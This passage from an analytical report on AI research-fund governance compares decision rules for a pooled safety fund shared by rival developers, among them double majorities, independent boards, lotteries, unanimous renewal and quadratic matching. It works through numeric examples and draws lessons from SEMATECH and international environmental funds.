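Because the law would apply to every leading developer, C could not avoid the cost by leaving a fund. But each company would choose its own projects unless it donated the computing power, so A could meet its whole obligation with safety research suited to its own models. Donating would be closer to a ring-fenced fund, since A, B and C could all give to the same non-profit.

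*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the pooled testing fund. Leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay outside experts to assess their models. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. If the 10 that A pays is in millions of dollars, it would correspond to $20 billion of capital spending at that rate.

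The plan aims to stop a company from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work. Koivula and Tlaie compare this danger to the collapse of the energy company Enron, which also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

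Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cite the Meridian Institute's original role there as a precedent for independent management. Under their plan, the companies would not choose the assessors, but the plan has no rules for withdrawing or for changing the fund's purpose. It also covers tests of existing models, not research into new safety methods.

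### When members cut their own safety work

A ring-fence controls what the fund spends but not what its members spend elsewhere. Suppose A, B and C each spent 4 a year on work like Q before they set up the reserve. If all three stop, the 18.75 in the reserve replaces 12 of existing spending, so the total rises by only 6.75. The replacement still has some value if the members had kept their earlier findings secret, because everyone can use the new ones. Economists have measured this kind of displacement in the chip consortium SEMATECH.

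*Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (Jaag, 2026) models a public authority that responds to donations in a similar way. The authority has 30 and spends 10 on each of three services. One donor gives 5 to the first service and another gives 1 to the second. The authority values the services equally, so it reallocates its own money until each has 12. It cuts its spending on the first service from 10 to 7, so the donor's 5 adds only 2 there.

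A rule could require the authority to keep spending 10 on each service that has a donor. The first service would then get 15 and the second 11, leaving 10 for the third. Jaag calls this *baseline additionality*, because each gift adds to what the authority was already spending. But the second service gets less than the 12 it would get without the rule, since it no longer shares in the first donor's gift.

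A stronger condition, which Jaag calls *portfolio preservation*, is that no service with a donor falls below the level it would reach if the authority could divide all the money freely. In the version of the model behind this example, a rule can raise one such service without lowering another only if each gift's share of all donations is at least as large as the share of the authority's budget that goes to the service it supports. The second donor's gift is a sixth of all donations, but the service it supports receives a third of the budget, so no rule can do this here. If that donor gave 4 instead of 1, free division would bring each service to 13, and the rule could guarantee up to 15 for the first service and 14 for the second.

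Developers have the same basic incentive. A's in-house budget corresponds to the authority's, and the fund's spending on Q to a gift. Once the fund supports Q, A has reason to move its own researchers to something else. The members could promise not to reduce their in-house work, much as American law requires that some federal education grants add to other funding rather than replace it. However, Jaag cites a 1980 review in which the US General Accounting Office warned that such rules can still allow substitution and shift the pressure to other parts of a budget. If A promised only to maintain its interpretability work, it could cut its work on robustness, so the promise should cover all its safety research.

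Members can also offset a reserve by moving other money within the fund. If A, B and C already spent 10 on Q by ordinary vote and then reserved 10 for it, A and B could move the unreserved 10 to P and leave Q no better off. A second ring-fence could create the problem that Jaag describes. One research line might keep its small reserve but lose its ordinary funding because a larger reserve for another line used up that budget.

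Jaag's solution is harder to apply to developers than the diagnosis is. The model has a fixed budget, a known starting point and enforceable commitments. A developer's budget may grow so quickly that a promise to match last year's spending soon means little. A developer could also cut its safety work before joining, to lower the level it had to maintain. The other members cannot easily see what it spends, and an auditor would need access to its whole research budget, not just its payment to the fund.

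### When almost anything counts as safety research

If the deed reserved money for "AI safety research", A and B could comply by spending the entire reserve on P, because testing the models they sell is safety research, even though it does almost nothing for C. C would still net −8.

A vague purpose could also allow work that mainly improves products. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. A fund that accepted safety-adjacent work could pay for almost anything that made a model more reliable. A list of approved fields would not solve this, since one field can include both safety research and product work.

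AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more about their own research and most projects will probably combine the two. It would therefore have auditors check that companies publish the research. A company that used its reserved computing power for capability research would pay for all of that research and share the results with its competitors. In its forecasts, AI Futures Project still assumes that the 25 percent of computing power reserved for safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research.

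Publication would discourage misuse less in a shared fund. A would bear only a third of the cost of a capability project, and once it had paid, choosing safety research instead would not get the money back. Publication also would not stop A and B from choosing P, because C could read the results and still have little use for them. Too much openness could also make the research less useful, since developers may refuse to let researchers use their latest code if it will become public.

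The deed should therefore include a test of who benefits. It could require researchers to try each method on models from all three developers, or on public models of the same kinds, and to publish the results. An outside reviewer could reject a proposal that suited only one company's products. This test would exclude P while leaving researchers free to choose their methods. The reviewer would still have to judge projects that improved both safety and capabilities.

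### When the research line becomes outdated

A purpose can also be too narrow. Suppose researchers exhaust the best ideas in Q, and its return to each developer falls from $0.60 to $0.20 for every $1 spent. With 62.5 percent of the budget still reserved for Q, A and B each net 1.25 and C nets −5.5. If a new research line returned $0.60 to each developer, moving the reserve to it would raise each one's net gain by 7.5. All three would want to move it, but the deed might not allow it. A court can sometimes change the purpose of a charitable trust if that purpose has become impracticable or wasteful, but a trust may not meet that test just because its research line produces less than another.

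In AI safety, there is a serious risk that a deed naming one technique would outlast the reasons for choosing it. When OpenAI announced the 20 percent promise, it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and thought it would probably add entirely new areas.

The members could set an expiry date, after which the ordinary vote would decide how to spend the money. A and B would then have reason to delay projects on Q until the reserve expired, so any unspent money should remain reserved. C would also expect A and B to move future budgets to P. With an exit cost of 6, C would leave if they did, so A and B would do better to renew the reserve. If the exit cost had risen above 9.33, C could no longer credibly threaten to leave, and A and B could let the reserve expire.

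A review clause carries less risk for C. Every two or three years, the members or an outside panel would decide whether Q was still the best use of the reserve. Whatever they decided, the money would stay reserved for research that helped all three developers. A and B should not be able to make this decision alone, since they would have reason to call Q outdated from the first year. But requiring unanimous consent would let one developer keep the money on a line of research that suited it.

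The members can fix the reserved share of the budget for longer than they fix the research line. In Gan's model of a single lab, the lab loses little by committing a constant share of its computing power to safety, even before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. Gan does not model the choice between safety projects, so the result does not support committing to Q itself. A, B and C could reserve 62.5 percent for five years, define the purpose as a problem to solve, such as detecting hidden behaviour in any member's models, and review the methods every two years. If the fund continued after the five years, the members could renew the reserve before the next payments fell due, so that C could see the new terms before committing more money.

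## Decision rules for a ring-fenced fund

A deed can reserve money for research that helps every member, but somebody still has to choose the projects and decide when the purpose needs to change. If A and B can make these decisions by simple majority, C's only protection is the wording of the deed.

To compare the alternatives, suppose the deed covers the whole budget of 30 and allows both P and Q. Under simple majority the money goes to P, which nets A and B 10 each and C −8. C leaves unless the exit cost is at least 9.33. Q would net each of them 8. No public record shows competing AI developers using any of the rules discussed here, so the evidence comes mainly from environmental funds run by governments and from voting theory.

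### Double majorities

Under a *double majority*, a proposal has to win by two separate counts. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, helps developing countries phase them out. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee and try to agree by consensus. If they fail, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee* requires two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of each group. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* explains that neither donors nor recipients should dominate the fund.

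The Global Environment Facility (GEF) finances environmental projects in developing countries. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) requires a vote to win the support of 60 percent of participating countries and of countries that provide 60 percent of contributions. The Green Climate Fund, a United Nations fund with equal numbers of donor and recipient seats, later adopted another version of this rule, according to the campaign group Third World Network.

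| Fund | What a proposal needs if consensus fails | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Two thirds of votes cast, with a majority of each group | Any five of the 14 members, or four from one group |
| GEF | Countries that make up 60% of participants and have paid 60% of all contributions | More than 40% of countries, or countries that have paid more than 40% |
| Green Climate Fund | Four fifths of votes cast, with no more than three votes against from either group | More than a fifth of those voting, or four from one group |

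The GEF's thresholds would not help C. A and B are two thirds of the members and pay two thirds of the money, so together they meet both thresholds without C. If the three paid 15, 9 and 6, A could block any proposal because it would supply half the money, but C still could not block one. A double majority helps C only if the second count includes voters who do not share A and B's interest in P.

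In the Multilateral Fund, those voters are the countries that have to stop using the chemicals, and the donors' money would achieve little without their cooperation. An AI fund has no exact equivalent. The researchers it funds come closest, but they would be voting on their own income. Smaller companies that build products on the leading models would benefit from safer models, though many depend on A or B for access. Government safety institutes and charities that pay into the fund are probably the best candidates, because they have the least commercial interest in P and would give some voice to people who neither make nor buy AI.

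Suppose such a group exists and prefers Q. It can keep the money on Q but cannot move it there from P, so the result depends on where the fund starts, as it does under unanimity. A double majority therefore suits a fund whose deed puts the money on Q from the beginning. Even then, if the second group consisted of researchers who worked on Q, they might refuse to move the money after they had run out of ideas for that work.

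Governments have seldom needed these thresholds. The GEF's council had never held a formal vote by 2009, according to *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo 2009), an evaluation that drew on interviews with 31 of the 32 council members. The procedure discourages voting, because members receive a written motion at one meeting and normally vote on it at the next, about six months later (rules reprinted in GEF 2024). *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit 2004) argues that the unused rule still matters, because members estimate how a vote would go and settle on something that could pass. The paper is partly advocacy, since Jakobeit wrote it for the German development ministry, which wanted the World Bank to adopt double majorities.

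Donors have kept much of their influence by other means. They negotiate their contributions in periodic talks, where they also discuss priorities. In Pérez del Castillo's interviews, 74 percent agreed that these talks largely shaped the objectives the council later adopted. A and B could likewise attach conditions to their next payment, whatever the voting threshold, which is a reason to collect several years' money in advance.

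The chair also has some power. The GEF's chief executive helps to set the agenda, submits draft decisions, chairs part of each meeting and judges when members have reached consensus. In an AI fund, A and B would gain from a friendly chair, but they would gain more from choosing the second group's members.

Counting all past contributions towards voting weight, as the GEF does, favours the founders. If a developer D joined A, B and C in the sixth year and paid 10 like the others, it would have supplied 5 percent of the money to date and each founder 32 percent. This rule could also discourage developers from leaving, without withholding any safety findings, if leaving meant giving up accumulated voting weight.

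### An independent scientific board

The members could also give up their votes on projects altogether. Researchers would submit proposals, a board of scientists would judge them against the purpose in the deed, and the trustee would pay for those the board chose. Members could still tell the board what they needed. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from carmakers and the US government, works in a similar way.

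A board that sought the largest total benefit would choose Q, which returns 54, over P, which returns 42. A and B would have no votes to combine, so they could only threaten to leave together and finance P themselves. The threat would be weak because each would then net 3.33 instead of 8. Each developer could still gain 4 by leaving alone and using Q for free, so the fund would need an exit cost of at least 4, less than half the 9.33 it needs when A and B control the money.

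The board could also move the money when Q became outdated, without needing any developer's permission. A board that only gave advice would be a weaker safeguard. The GEF's scientific panel, for example, does not decide which projects to finance, and the council it advises also approves its mandate and composition. A and B could ignore or change a panel of that kind.

The obvious way to manipulate a board with the power to decide is through appointments. If a majority of the developers chose its members, A and B would choose all of them. Letting each developer appoint one scientist would reproduce the vote of two against one. An outside body such as a scientific academy could instead list nine candidates for five seats, let each developer strike out one name, and draw the five members by lot from the remaining six. Each developer could then exclude the candidate it trusted least, but none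 could guarantee a particular person a seat.

The appointees also need protection after they start. The GEF's council can remove the chief executive only for cause, and an AI fund could protect its board members in the same way and give them long, staggered terms. The trustee should pay the board from money the developers have already handed over, so that A and B cannot respond to an unwelcome grant by cutting the board's budget.

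Control over information is harder to remove. Researchers need the developers' cooperation to study the newest models, and A could give generous access to teams working on P while delaying those working on Q. The board might then choose P because its projects looked more practical. To prevent this, the deed could require each developer to give every approved project access on the same terms. The deed would also need a rule on scientists' conflicts of interest.

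Persuading developers to pay may be the greater difficulty. Pérez del Castillo observes that the countries supplying most of the GEF's money will do so only if they have some control over its use. OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project without getting influence over the grants, but the gift was too small to show what terms a developer would accept from a fund that took a large share of its safety budget.

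### Letting each member direct its own contribution

Each developer could keep control of the 10 it pays and spend it on any research line the deed allows. A and B would send their combined 20 to P, and C would send its 10 to Q, so two thirds of the budget would support P and one third Q. A and B would each receive 13.33 from P and 6 from Q, for a net gain of 9.33. C would receive 1.33 from P and 6 from Q, for a net loss of 2.67.

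The coalition no longer controls C's money, and C's loss falls by two thirds. If the deed requires the remaining members to keep spending in the same proportions, the exit cost needed to keep C in also falls, from 9.33 to 7.56. If C left, A and B would have to spend 13.33 on P and 6.67 on Q. C would receive 4.89 without contributing, which is 7.56 more than the −2.67 it nets by staying.

Without that condition, A and B would keep sending their own 20 to P after C left. C would save 10 and lose the 6 it had been getting from its own spending on Q, so an exit cost of 4 would offset its gain. Freezing the proportions would protect research on Q but make exit more attractive.

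Self-direction also prevents the voting cycle that research line X could cause. A benefits most from X, B from P and C from Q, so each line would receive 10 every year. No new majority could redirect the whole fund, because nobody would control anyone else's share. Research teams would have steadier funding, though B would net only 3.33 and C 2.

Voting theorists describe the protection this rule gives using the concept of the *core*. An allocation is in the core if no group of voters could take its proportional share of the budget and buy something that all of them prefer. Spending everything on P is not in the core, because C receives only 2 from P but would receive 6 if its share of 10 were spent on Q. The two-thirds split and spending everything on Q are both in the core. Requiring an allocation to be in the core therefore rules out the treatment that C gets under simple majority, but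 does not guarantee that the group chooses the best research.

*Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) studies this property in elections where voters approve or reject candidates. The candidates can represent projects of equal cost that a fund either supports or refuses. With at most eight equally weighted voters, there is always at least one selection in the core. This result would apply to a fund of leading developers if each cared only about how many of the projects it approved were funded. It is not known whether the result holds for every number of voters.

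Their paper also includes an example in which a formula that looks even-handed gives two voters less than they could get by pooling their shares. Three voters share a budget for three projects, which can be funded in part. The mixture that maximises the product of the voters' benefits gives each of them the equivalent of 1.33 approved projects. But two of the voters share a favourite, and with two thirds of the budget they could have had 1.5 each. A fund that replaced self-direction with such a formula could give two members with common interests a reason to break away.

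The weakness of self-direction is that each developer ignores how its choice benefits the others, so the group nets 16, compared with 24 if everything went to Q. The three could still agree to put everything into Q, and C would bargain from a better position. If they divided the gain equally, A and B would end up with 12 each and C with zero, instead of the −4 it gets when bargaining starts from P.

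A developer could abuse its freedom to choose where its contribution goes by sending the money to a friendly laboratory for work on the developer's own products, so the trustee would have to check each choice against the deed. Members might also wait to see what others supported. If one member was certain to fund a project, another that valued the project could spend its own money elsewhere and leave the first to pay. Asking all members to submit their choices at the same time would make such waiting harder.

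### Lotteries and conditional consent

A *random ballot* gives each member a chance of winning instead of a share of the money. Each developer writes down the line it wants, and the trustee draws one of the three ballots and gives the whole budget to that line. P has a two-thirds chance of winning and Q has a one-third chance. A and B can each expect to net (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 8) = 9.33, and C can expect a net loss of 2.67.

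These averages equal the results of self-direction, but in any one year C would net either 8 or −8. If the trustee held a draw every year for five years, P would have a 13 percent chance of winning every time. Annual draws would also interrupt research, while a single draw for all five years would make luck matter even more.

A lottery is more useful as a threat that encourages compromise. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) introduces Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), a method in which voters can offer to give up their chance of winning if enough others do the same.

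1. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter will approve the option if fewer than 30 percent of all voters do not approve it.
2. For each option, the administrator arranges the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest. Starting at the bottom, the administrator looks for the first ballot whose rating is greater than the percentage of ballots with lower ratings. That ballot and all those above it approve the option.
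3. The administrator draws one ballot at random. Of the options that this ballot approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

Suppose A and B each rate P at 100 and Q at 30, and C rates P at 0 and Q at 100. The lowest rating for Q is 30, and 0 percent of ballots are below it, so all three approve Q. C's rating of 0 for P fails the test, but A and B pass because only 33 percent of ballots rate P lower than they do. Q has three approvals and P has two, so Q wins whichever ballot the administrator draws.

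Now suppose B lowers its rating of Q to 0, so it no longer approves Q. A's rating of 30 no longer counts as approval either, because B's ballot alone is 33 percent of the total. Only C still approves Q, so P wins if the administrator draws A's or B's ballot. A's offer lapses when B refuses, so A can make it without risking being the only one to give up P.

The method can also produce partial agreement. If two factions have different favourites but both like a third option almost as much, they can pool their shares of the probability on it. A faction that dislikes the compromise keeps its own share. A fixed coalition with two thirds of the ballots can secure at most a two-thirds chance unless it brings in extra voters. A company with several subsidiaries should therefore get only one ballot.

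A and B would not consent to Q without payment. Each expects 9.33 from the fallback lottery and would get 8 from Q, so each would do best to rate Q at 0, even though an honest rating might be high, since Q is worth 18 to them and P 20. To win their consent, C would have to pay each of them at least 1.33, or 2.67 in total. C could easily afford this, since it would gain 10.67 from the move. Under simple majority, with P as the current allocation, the same agreement would cost C at least 4.

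C's threat to leave could also persuade A and B to approve Q, but only if C can still leave after the draw. With an exit cost of 6 and a locked allocation, C would stay if Q won and leave if P won. A and B would then have a one-third chance of netting 8 and a two-thirds chance of netting 3.33, an average of 4.89. They would do better to approve Q and get 8 for certain.

If C had to decide before the draw, the threat would disappear. Staying would give it an expected −2.67, while leaving would give it 1.33 − 6 = −4.67, since A and B would choose P. A ring-fenced fund that collects the money before holding the lottery would have the same effect for that year. The draw should therefore come before the payments fall due, even though collecting money early is generally an advantage.

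Heitzig and Simmons tested MaxParC in over 2.5 million simulated group decisions. On a scale where a voter's least preferred option scores 0 and their favourite 100, average satisfaction was about 61 under MaxParC, 57 under random ballot and 67 under several familiar majority methods. Most simulated voters usually preferred the majority methods' results. MaxParC involved about 60 percent as much randomness as random ballot, and strategic voters gained no clear advantage over the others.

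These figures are weak evidence for a fund with three members. Lottery methods are fair on average over many decisions, and Heitzig and Simmons consider them best suited to everyday choices, but a research fund might make one large decision every few years. Heitzig and Simmons also suggest that the same methods could divide a budget, with each probability becoming a share of the money. That would spare C the risk of an unlucky draw. If nobody compromised, the fund would spend two thirds on P and one third on Q, as under self-direction.

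Their other method, the Nash Lottery, chooses the probabilities that maximise the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected ratings. Its result can depend heavily on honest ratings. If the three developers reported the true benefits of P and Q, it would choose Q with certainty. If each rated the other side's line at 0, the probabilities would return to two thirds for P and one third for Q. Under either method, A and B can fall back on the lottery by pretending that Q is worthless to them.

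### Unanimous renewal with refunds

Under an ordinary unanimity rule, the money stays on P because the current allocation continues when a vote fails. The developers could change this default by making the allocation expire at the end of each period. Before the next period, each developer would pay 10 to the trustee, and all three would have to approve the next budget by a set date. If they did not, the trustee would return the money and the fund would stop.

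C would refuse P, since P would leave it with −8 and a refund would leave it with zero. A and B would then have to choose between Q, which gives them 8 each, and nothing. They should accept Q, because even if they could finance P by themselves after the fund closed, each would net only 3.33.

If the fund can divide its budget, A and B could still try for a compromise. C would do better with any share for Q above 50 percent than with a refund and no research. If C expected A and B to continue P without it, it would accept no less than 58.3 percent, because it could refuse and get 1.33 for free. Bargaining would settle the share between C's minimum and 100 percent. The right to make the last proposal before the deadline would be valuable, so the deed should specify who has it.

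The rule becomes more dangerous when the members benefit unequally. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that Q returns 27 to A, 18 to B and 9 to C, and that it is the only line available. With equal payments of 10, they would net 17, 8 and −1. If renewal failed, A would lose 17, B would lose 8 and C would gain 1. A transfer of slightly more than 1 would give C reason to agree, but C could demand up to 25 before A and B would both prefer to close the fund.

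C can credibly threaten not to renew because it would lose nothing if the fund ended. When all three net 8, a member that refuses to renew loses as much as each of the others. In the unequal case, B might hold out too, since A has far more to lose than B does. If each of the three insisted on a net gain of 10, their demands would total 30, but the fund produces only 24, so renewal would fail and they would lose all 24.

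Letting A and B continue without C would limit how much C could demand, but it would also raise the minimum payment C would accept to stay. If A and B spent 20 on Q without C, A would net 8 and B 2, so together they would pay C at most 15 to stay. C would receive 6 without paying anything, and would need at least 7 to stay. Charging members by benefit works better if they can agree on the figures. With charges of 15, 10 and 5, A, B and C would net 12, 8 and 4, so each would lose something if renewal failed.

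When the Green Climate Fund required consensus for each project, a single board member could block funding. According to The Fiji Times' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*, the American board member blocked a Chinese project in 2018, although the United States had gone back on a $2 billion pledge. In 2017, Britain refused to support rural development grants for Argentina and Paraguay. The board later adopted its four-fifths rule so that no single country could stop a project.

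A member that blocks the whole budget loses more than one that vetoes a single project in another country. A, B and C should therefore vote on renewal as a package and leave decisions on individual grants to someone else. A developer might still block renewal, and accept the loss, to slow down a rival that urgently needed the research. The Green Climate Fund's experience could understate this risk because its members do not compete with one another in a single market.

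Refunds create a further loophole. If Q were the only line and A and B would restart the fund without C, C could vote against renewal, take back its 10 and net 12 as a free-rider, without paying an exit cost. The trustee could keep C's deposit if the others restarted, but if P were also available, A and B might then propose P to provoke C into refusing. An outside reviewer would have to decide whether C had refused a budget that offered it a fair return.

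### Quadratic matching with public money

Public money could make contributions to Q more attractive. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory insurance scheme in which developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of its risk. The government would use the fees to add to developers' contributions to safety research projects. A developer could decline to support a project but could not avoid the fee, so the matching money would not depend on any developer's willingness to keep participating.

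Trout takes the matching formula from a 2019 design by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If *n* contributors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, its total funding is

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*cₙ*)².

The public pays the difference between *F* and what the contributors gave. The formula gives a project more money for having many supporters than for having a rich one.

| Contributions to one project | Private money | Public match | Total |
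|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gives 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two developers give 10 each | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Three developers give 10 each | 30 | 60 | 90 |

When three developers match each other's contributions to Q, an extra $1 from one of them raises the total by about $3. The contributor gets back $1.80 instead of $0.60. Without matching, $1 spent on Q returns the same $1.80 to all three developers combined, so matching makes each developer's private incentive equal to the group's. If Q remained equally productive with a budget of 90, each developer would receive 54 and net 44. C would get only 24 by leaving, so it would stay even with no exit cost.

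A and B would also prefer Q. If they both moved their money to P, P would receive 40 and Q would receive only C's 10. Each would then net 22.67, about half of what it gets when all three support Q. A match this generous would break up the coalition, but the public would pay 60, twice as much as the developers.

A government would probably limit the match. Suppose it offered only 10 a year and each developer gave its whole contribution to one line. If all three chose Q, each would net 14. If A and B chose P, they would net 16 each and C would net −2, because C, contributing alone, would not qualify for the match and A and B would collect all of it. With this limit, the public money would strengthen the coalition of A and B. They would prefer Q only if the government offered more than 24.4. A limit also weakens the incentive to give, because further contributions go unmatched once the matching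 money has run out.

Trout warns of two ways to cheat. A single contributor can pretend to be several. If A sent 10 to P through ten affiliates that gave 1 each, P would receive 100, and the public would pay 90 of it. Contributors can also support one another's projects. If A and B each gave 10 to a project that suited only the giver, neither project would receive a match. If each instead gave 5 to both projects, each project would receive 20, and the public would pay half.

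False identities should be easy to catch among a few well-known companies, but collusion would be harder to stop. With thousands of donors, an administrator might notice that the same people always gave together, but if two of three developers always support the same project, they may be conspiring or may honestly want the same research. They also have to talk to each other to run the fund. Trout recommends basic defences against collusion and fraud, and acknowledges that the mechanism needs more testing. For a fund this small, testing who benefits from a project would probably protect public money better than trying to detect collusion.

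### How the rules compare

The members can use different rules for different decisions. The GEF can spend money with two 60 percent majorities but needs consensus to amend its charter. A, B and C could let a board choose projects and require a double majority or a unanimous vote to change the fund's purpose. The table assumes that an outside trustee holds the money and that A and B vote together.

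| Rule | Protection of minorities | Ability to reallocate | Exposure to hold-outs | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double majority | Good if the second group is independent and the fund starts on Q; none for C under the GEF's thresholds | Low, because either group can keep the money where it is | High; a blocking group is enough | Through the choice of the second group, the chair and conditions on new payments |
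| Independent scientific board | Good, if the board serves all members | High; no developer's consent needed | Low | High if A and B control appointments, budgets or access to models |
| Members direct their own money | Partial; C controls only its own third | Each member can move its share at once; nobody can move the rest | Low | Low for the fund as a whole, but members can favour their own products |
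| Random ballot | A one-third chance for C, with large losses in bad years | High but unpredictable | Low | Through extra ballots for affiliated companies |
| MaxParC | At least the same chance, and more if members compromise | High if A and B consent to Q | Moderate; one refusal restores the lottery | Through extra ballots and misleading ratings |
| Unanimous renewal with refunds | Strong; C can refuse P | High at each renewal if all members gain | Very high when benefits are unequal | Low, apart from control over the final proposal |
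| Quadratic matching | Weak with a small match; strong when the match is large enough to draw A and B to Q | Depends on the size of the match | Low | High among a few large funders, through collusion |

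## What research consortia in other industries show

Competing AI developers have not tried most of these rules, but competitors in other American industries have jointly funded research for decades. Chip makers voted on a shared programme, electric utilities chose among programmes, and carmakers funded an independent board. The tobacco companies also had a scientific board, which they used to mislead the public.

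### SEMATECH and its change of agenda

In August 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH to catch up with Japanese rivals in manufacturing computer chips. It spent about $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid up to half. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

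| Semiconductor sales | Annual dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

SEMATECH's minimum contribution of $1 million a year kept small companies out. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had not joined, and most said their companies were too small to afford it (*Lessons Learned From SEMATECH*, 1992).

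According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), SEMATECH's members committed to full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Each company and an association of equipment suppliers had a seat on the board. Irwin and Klenow mention that larger companies reputedly had more say over the research, even though each had only one seat.

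A member's payment largely determined how many of its engineers it could send to SEMATECH's laboratory in Austin, Texas. In September 1989, each company had between 3 and 27 employees there. Several executives thought that know-how spread most easily through personal contact, so a company that left would lose something it could not get from published results. A shared safety fund could offer similar placements, which would give members a reason to stay without withholding the findings.

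SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, mainly on a factory for demonstrating new production methods. In 1989, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. GAO reports that the consortium then made those suppliers its priority. It cut its work on production methods and dropped the testing, assembly and packaging of finished chips.

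By 1991, SEMATECH was spending about 48 percent of its budget on outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. Irwin and Klenow cite a trade magazine that put spending on projects with equipment makers at $130 million out of $233 million, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. By 1992, SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. GAO concluded that if the consortium had studied the suppliers properly at the start, it could have moved money to them sooner and perhaps built a cheaper factory.

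*Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Webre, 1990), suggests why rivals in a consortium could agree to work on better equipment. Better equipment changed the competition among suppliers but had little direct effect on competition among most of the members. AI developers might likewise find it easier to pay outside groups for tests and monitoring tools, as the AI Safety Fund does, than to pool methods they use in their own products.

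Three members left SEMATECH, complaining that it had abandoned its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips in favour of giving cash to equipment companies. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris Corporation followed in January 1993, according to Irwin and Klenow. *SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, dates all three departures to 1992. Press reports in February 1994 said that AT&T's chip division had also given notice that it might leave.

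SEMATECH therefore made the kind of reallocation that A and B block in the example. It lost members that preferred the old programme, but the other 11 continued.

LSI Logic and Micron may have left SEMATECH for reasons beyond their complaints about its new agenda. By January 1992, the initial four-year commitment was ending, and the companies had less to lose by leaving than a year earlier because SEMATECH had just made free-riding easier. Originally, suppliers had to wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with SEMATECH's help, and only members could license its knowledge for the first two years. SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 after non-members and suppliers attacked it. Members could still order new equipment first, which put them about six to nine months ahead.

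Evidence on how much outsiders benefited is mixed. The ten non-members that GAO interviewed generally reported little or no benefit from SEMATECH's research. However, Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan in which non-members' share prices seemed to rise somewhat after SEMATECH's technical announcements. Investors may have expected benefits that the non-members' executives had not yet seen, or the executives may have had reason to understate them.

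The government provided half the budget but had limited control, because Congress had restricted the Defense Department's power to change the research programme. Congress also created an advisory council of business leaders and officials to provide outside direction. In November 1989, GAO found that the council had never met, because the government had not appointed its seven industry members. An AI fund could avoid this by forbidding its trustee to release money until the independent board had been appointed.

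Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, and its members then paid more than they had while the government was matching their dues. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence that a substantial share of the members found the consortium worthwhile. The higher payments do not show how much the public gained from the earlier subsidy.

Foreign companies joined SEMATECH later in the 1990s, and its agenda became contentious again. Motorola complained that the consortium's priorities had changed with the new members, Tech Monitor reports. SEMATECH also found it harder to identify research that rivals would share, since each spent far more on its own work and guarded its manufacturing methods.

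### What happened to members' own research

SEMATECH did not restrict what its members spent on their own research. Irwin and Klenow considered two ways membership might affect that spending. Under the *commitment hypothesis*, the consortium gets companies to pay for work that benefits their rivals, so total research spending rises. Under the *sharing hypothesis*, the consortium does research once that several companies would otherwise have done separately, so spending falls.

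They write a member's useful research as

*useful research* = *own research* + (1 + *λ*) × *θ* × *S*.

Here *S* is the total that members pay in, *λ* is what the government adds for each $1 of that, and *θ* is how much of a company's own research spending each $1 spent by the consortium can replace. Suppose 14 members of equal size each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches their dues. The consortium then spends 28 percent of one member's sales. Each member can cut its own research by 28*θ* percent of sales without losing any knowledge, which saves it 28*θ* − 1 percent of sales after dues.

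Irwin and Klenow estimated SEMATECH's effect by comparing research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members. They used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's members. They controlled for the previous year's spending, the company's age, lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes in each year.

SEMATECH membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. Irwin and Klenow used a rough middle value of 1.4 points. In 1991, the members in their sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6 percent of sales. By that estimate, they would have spent 12 percent without SEMATECH, or about $300 million more. The $2.2 billion includes their dues, so they must have cut spending on their own laboratories by more than $300 million.

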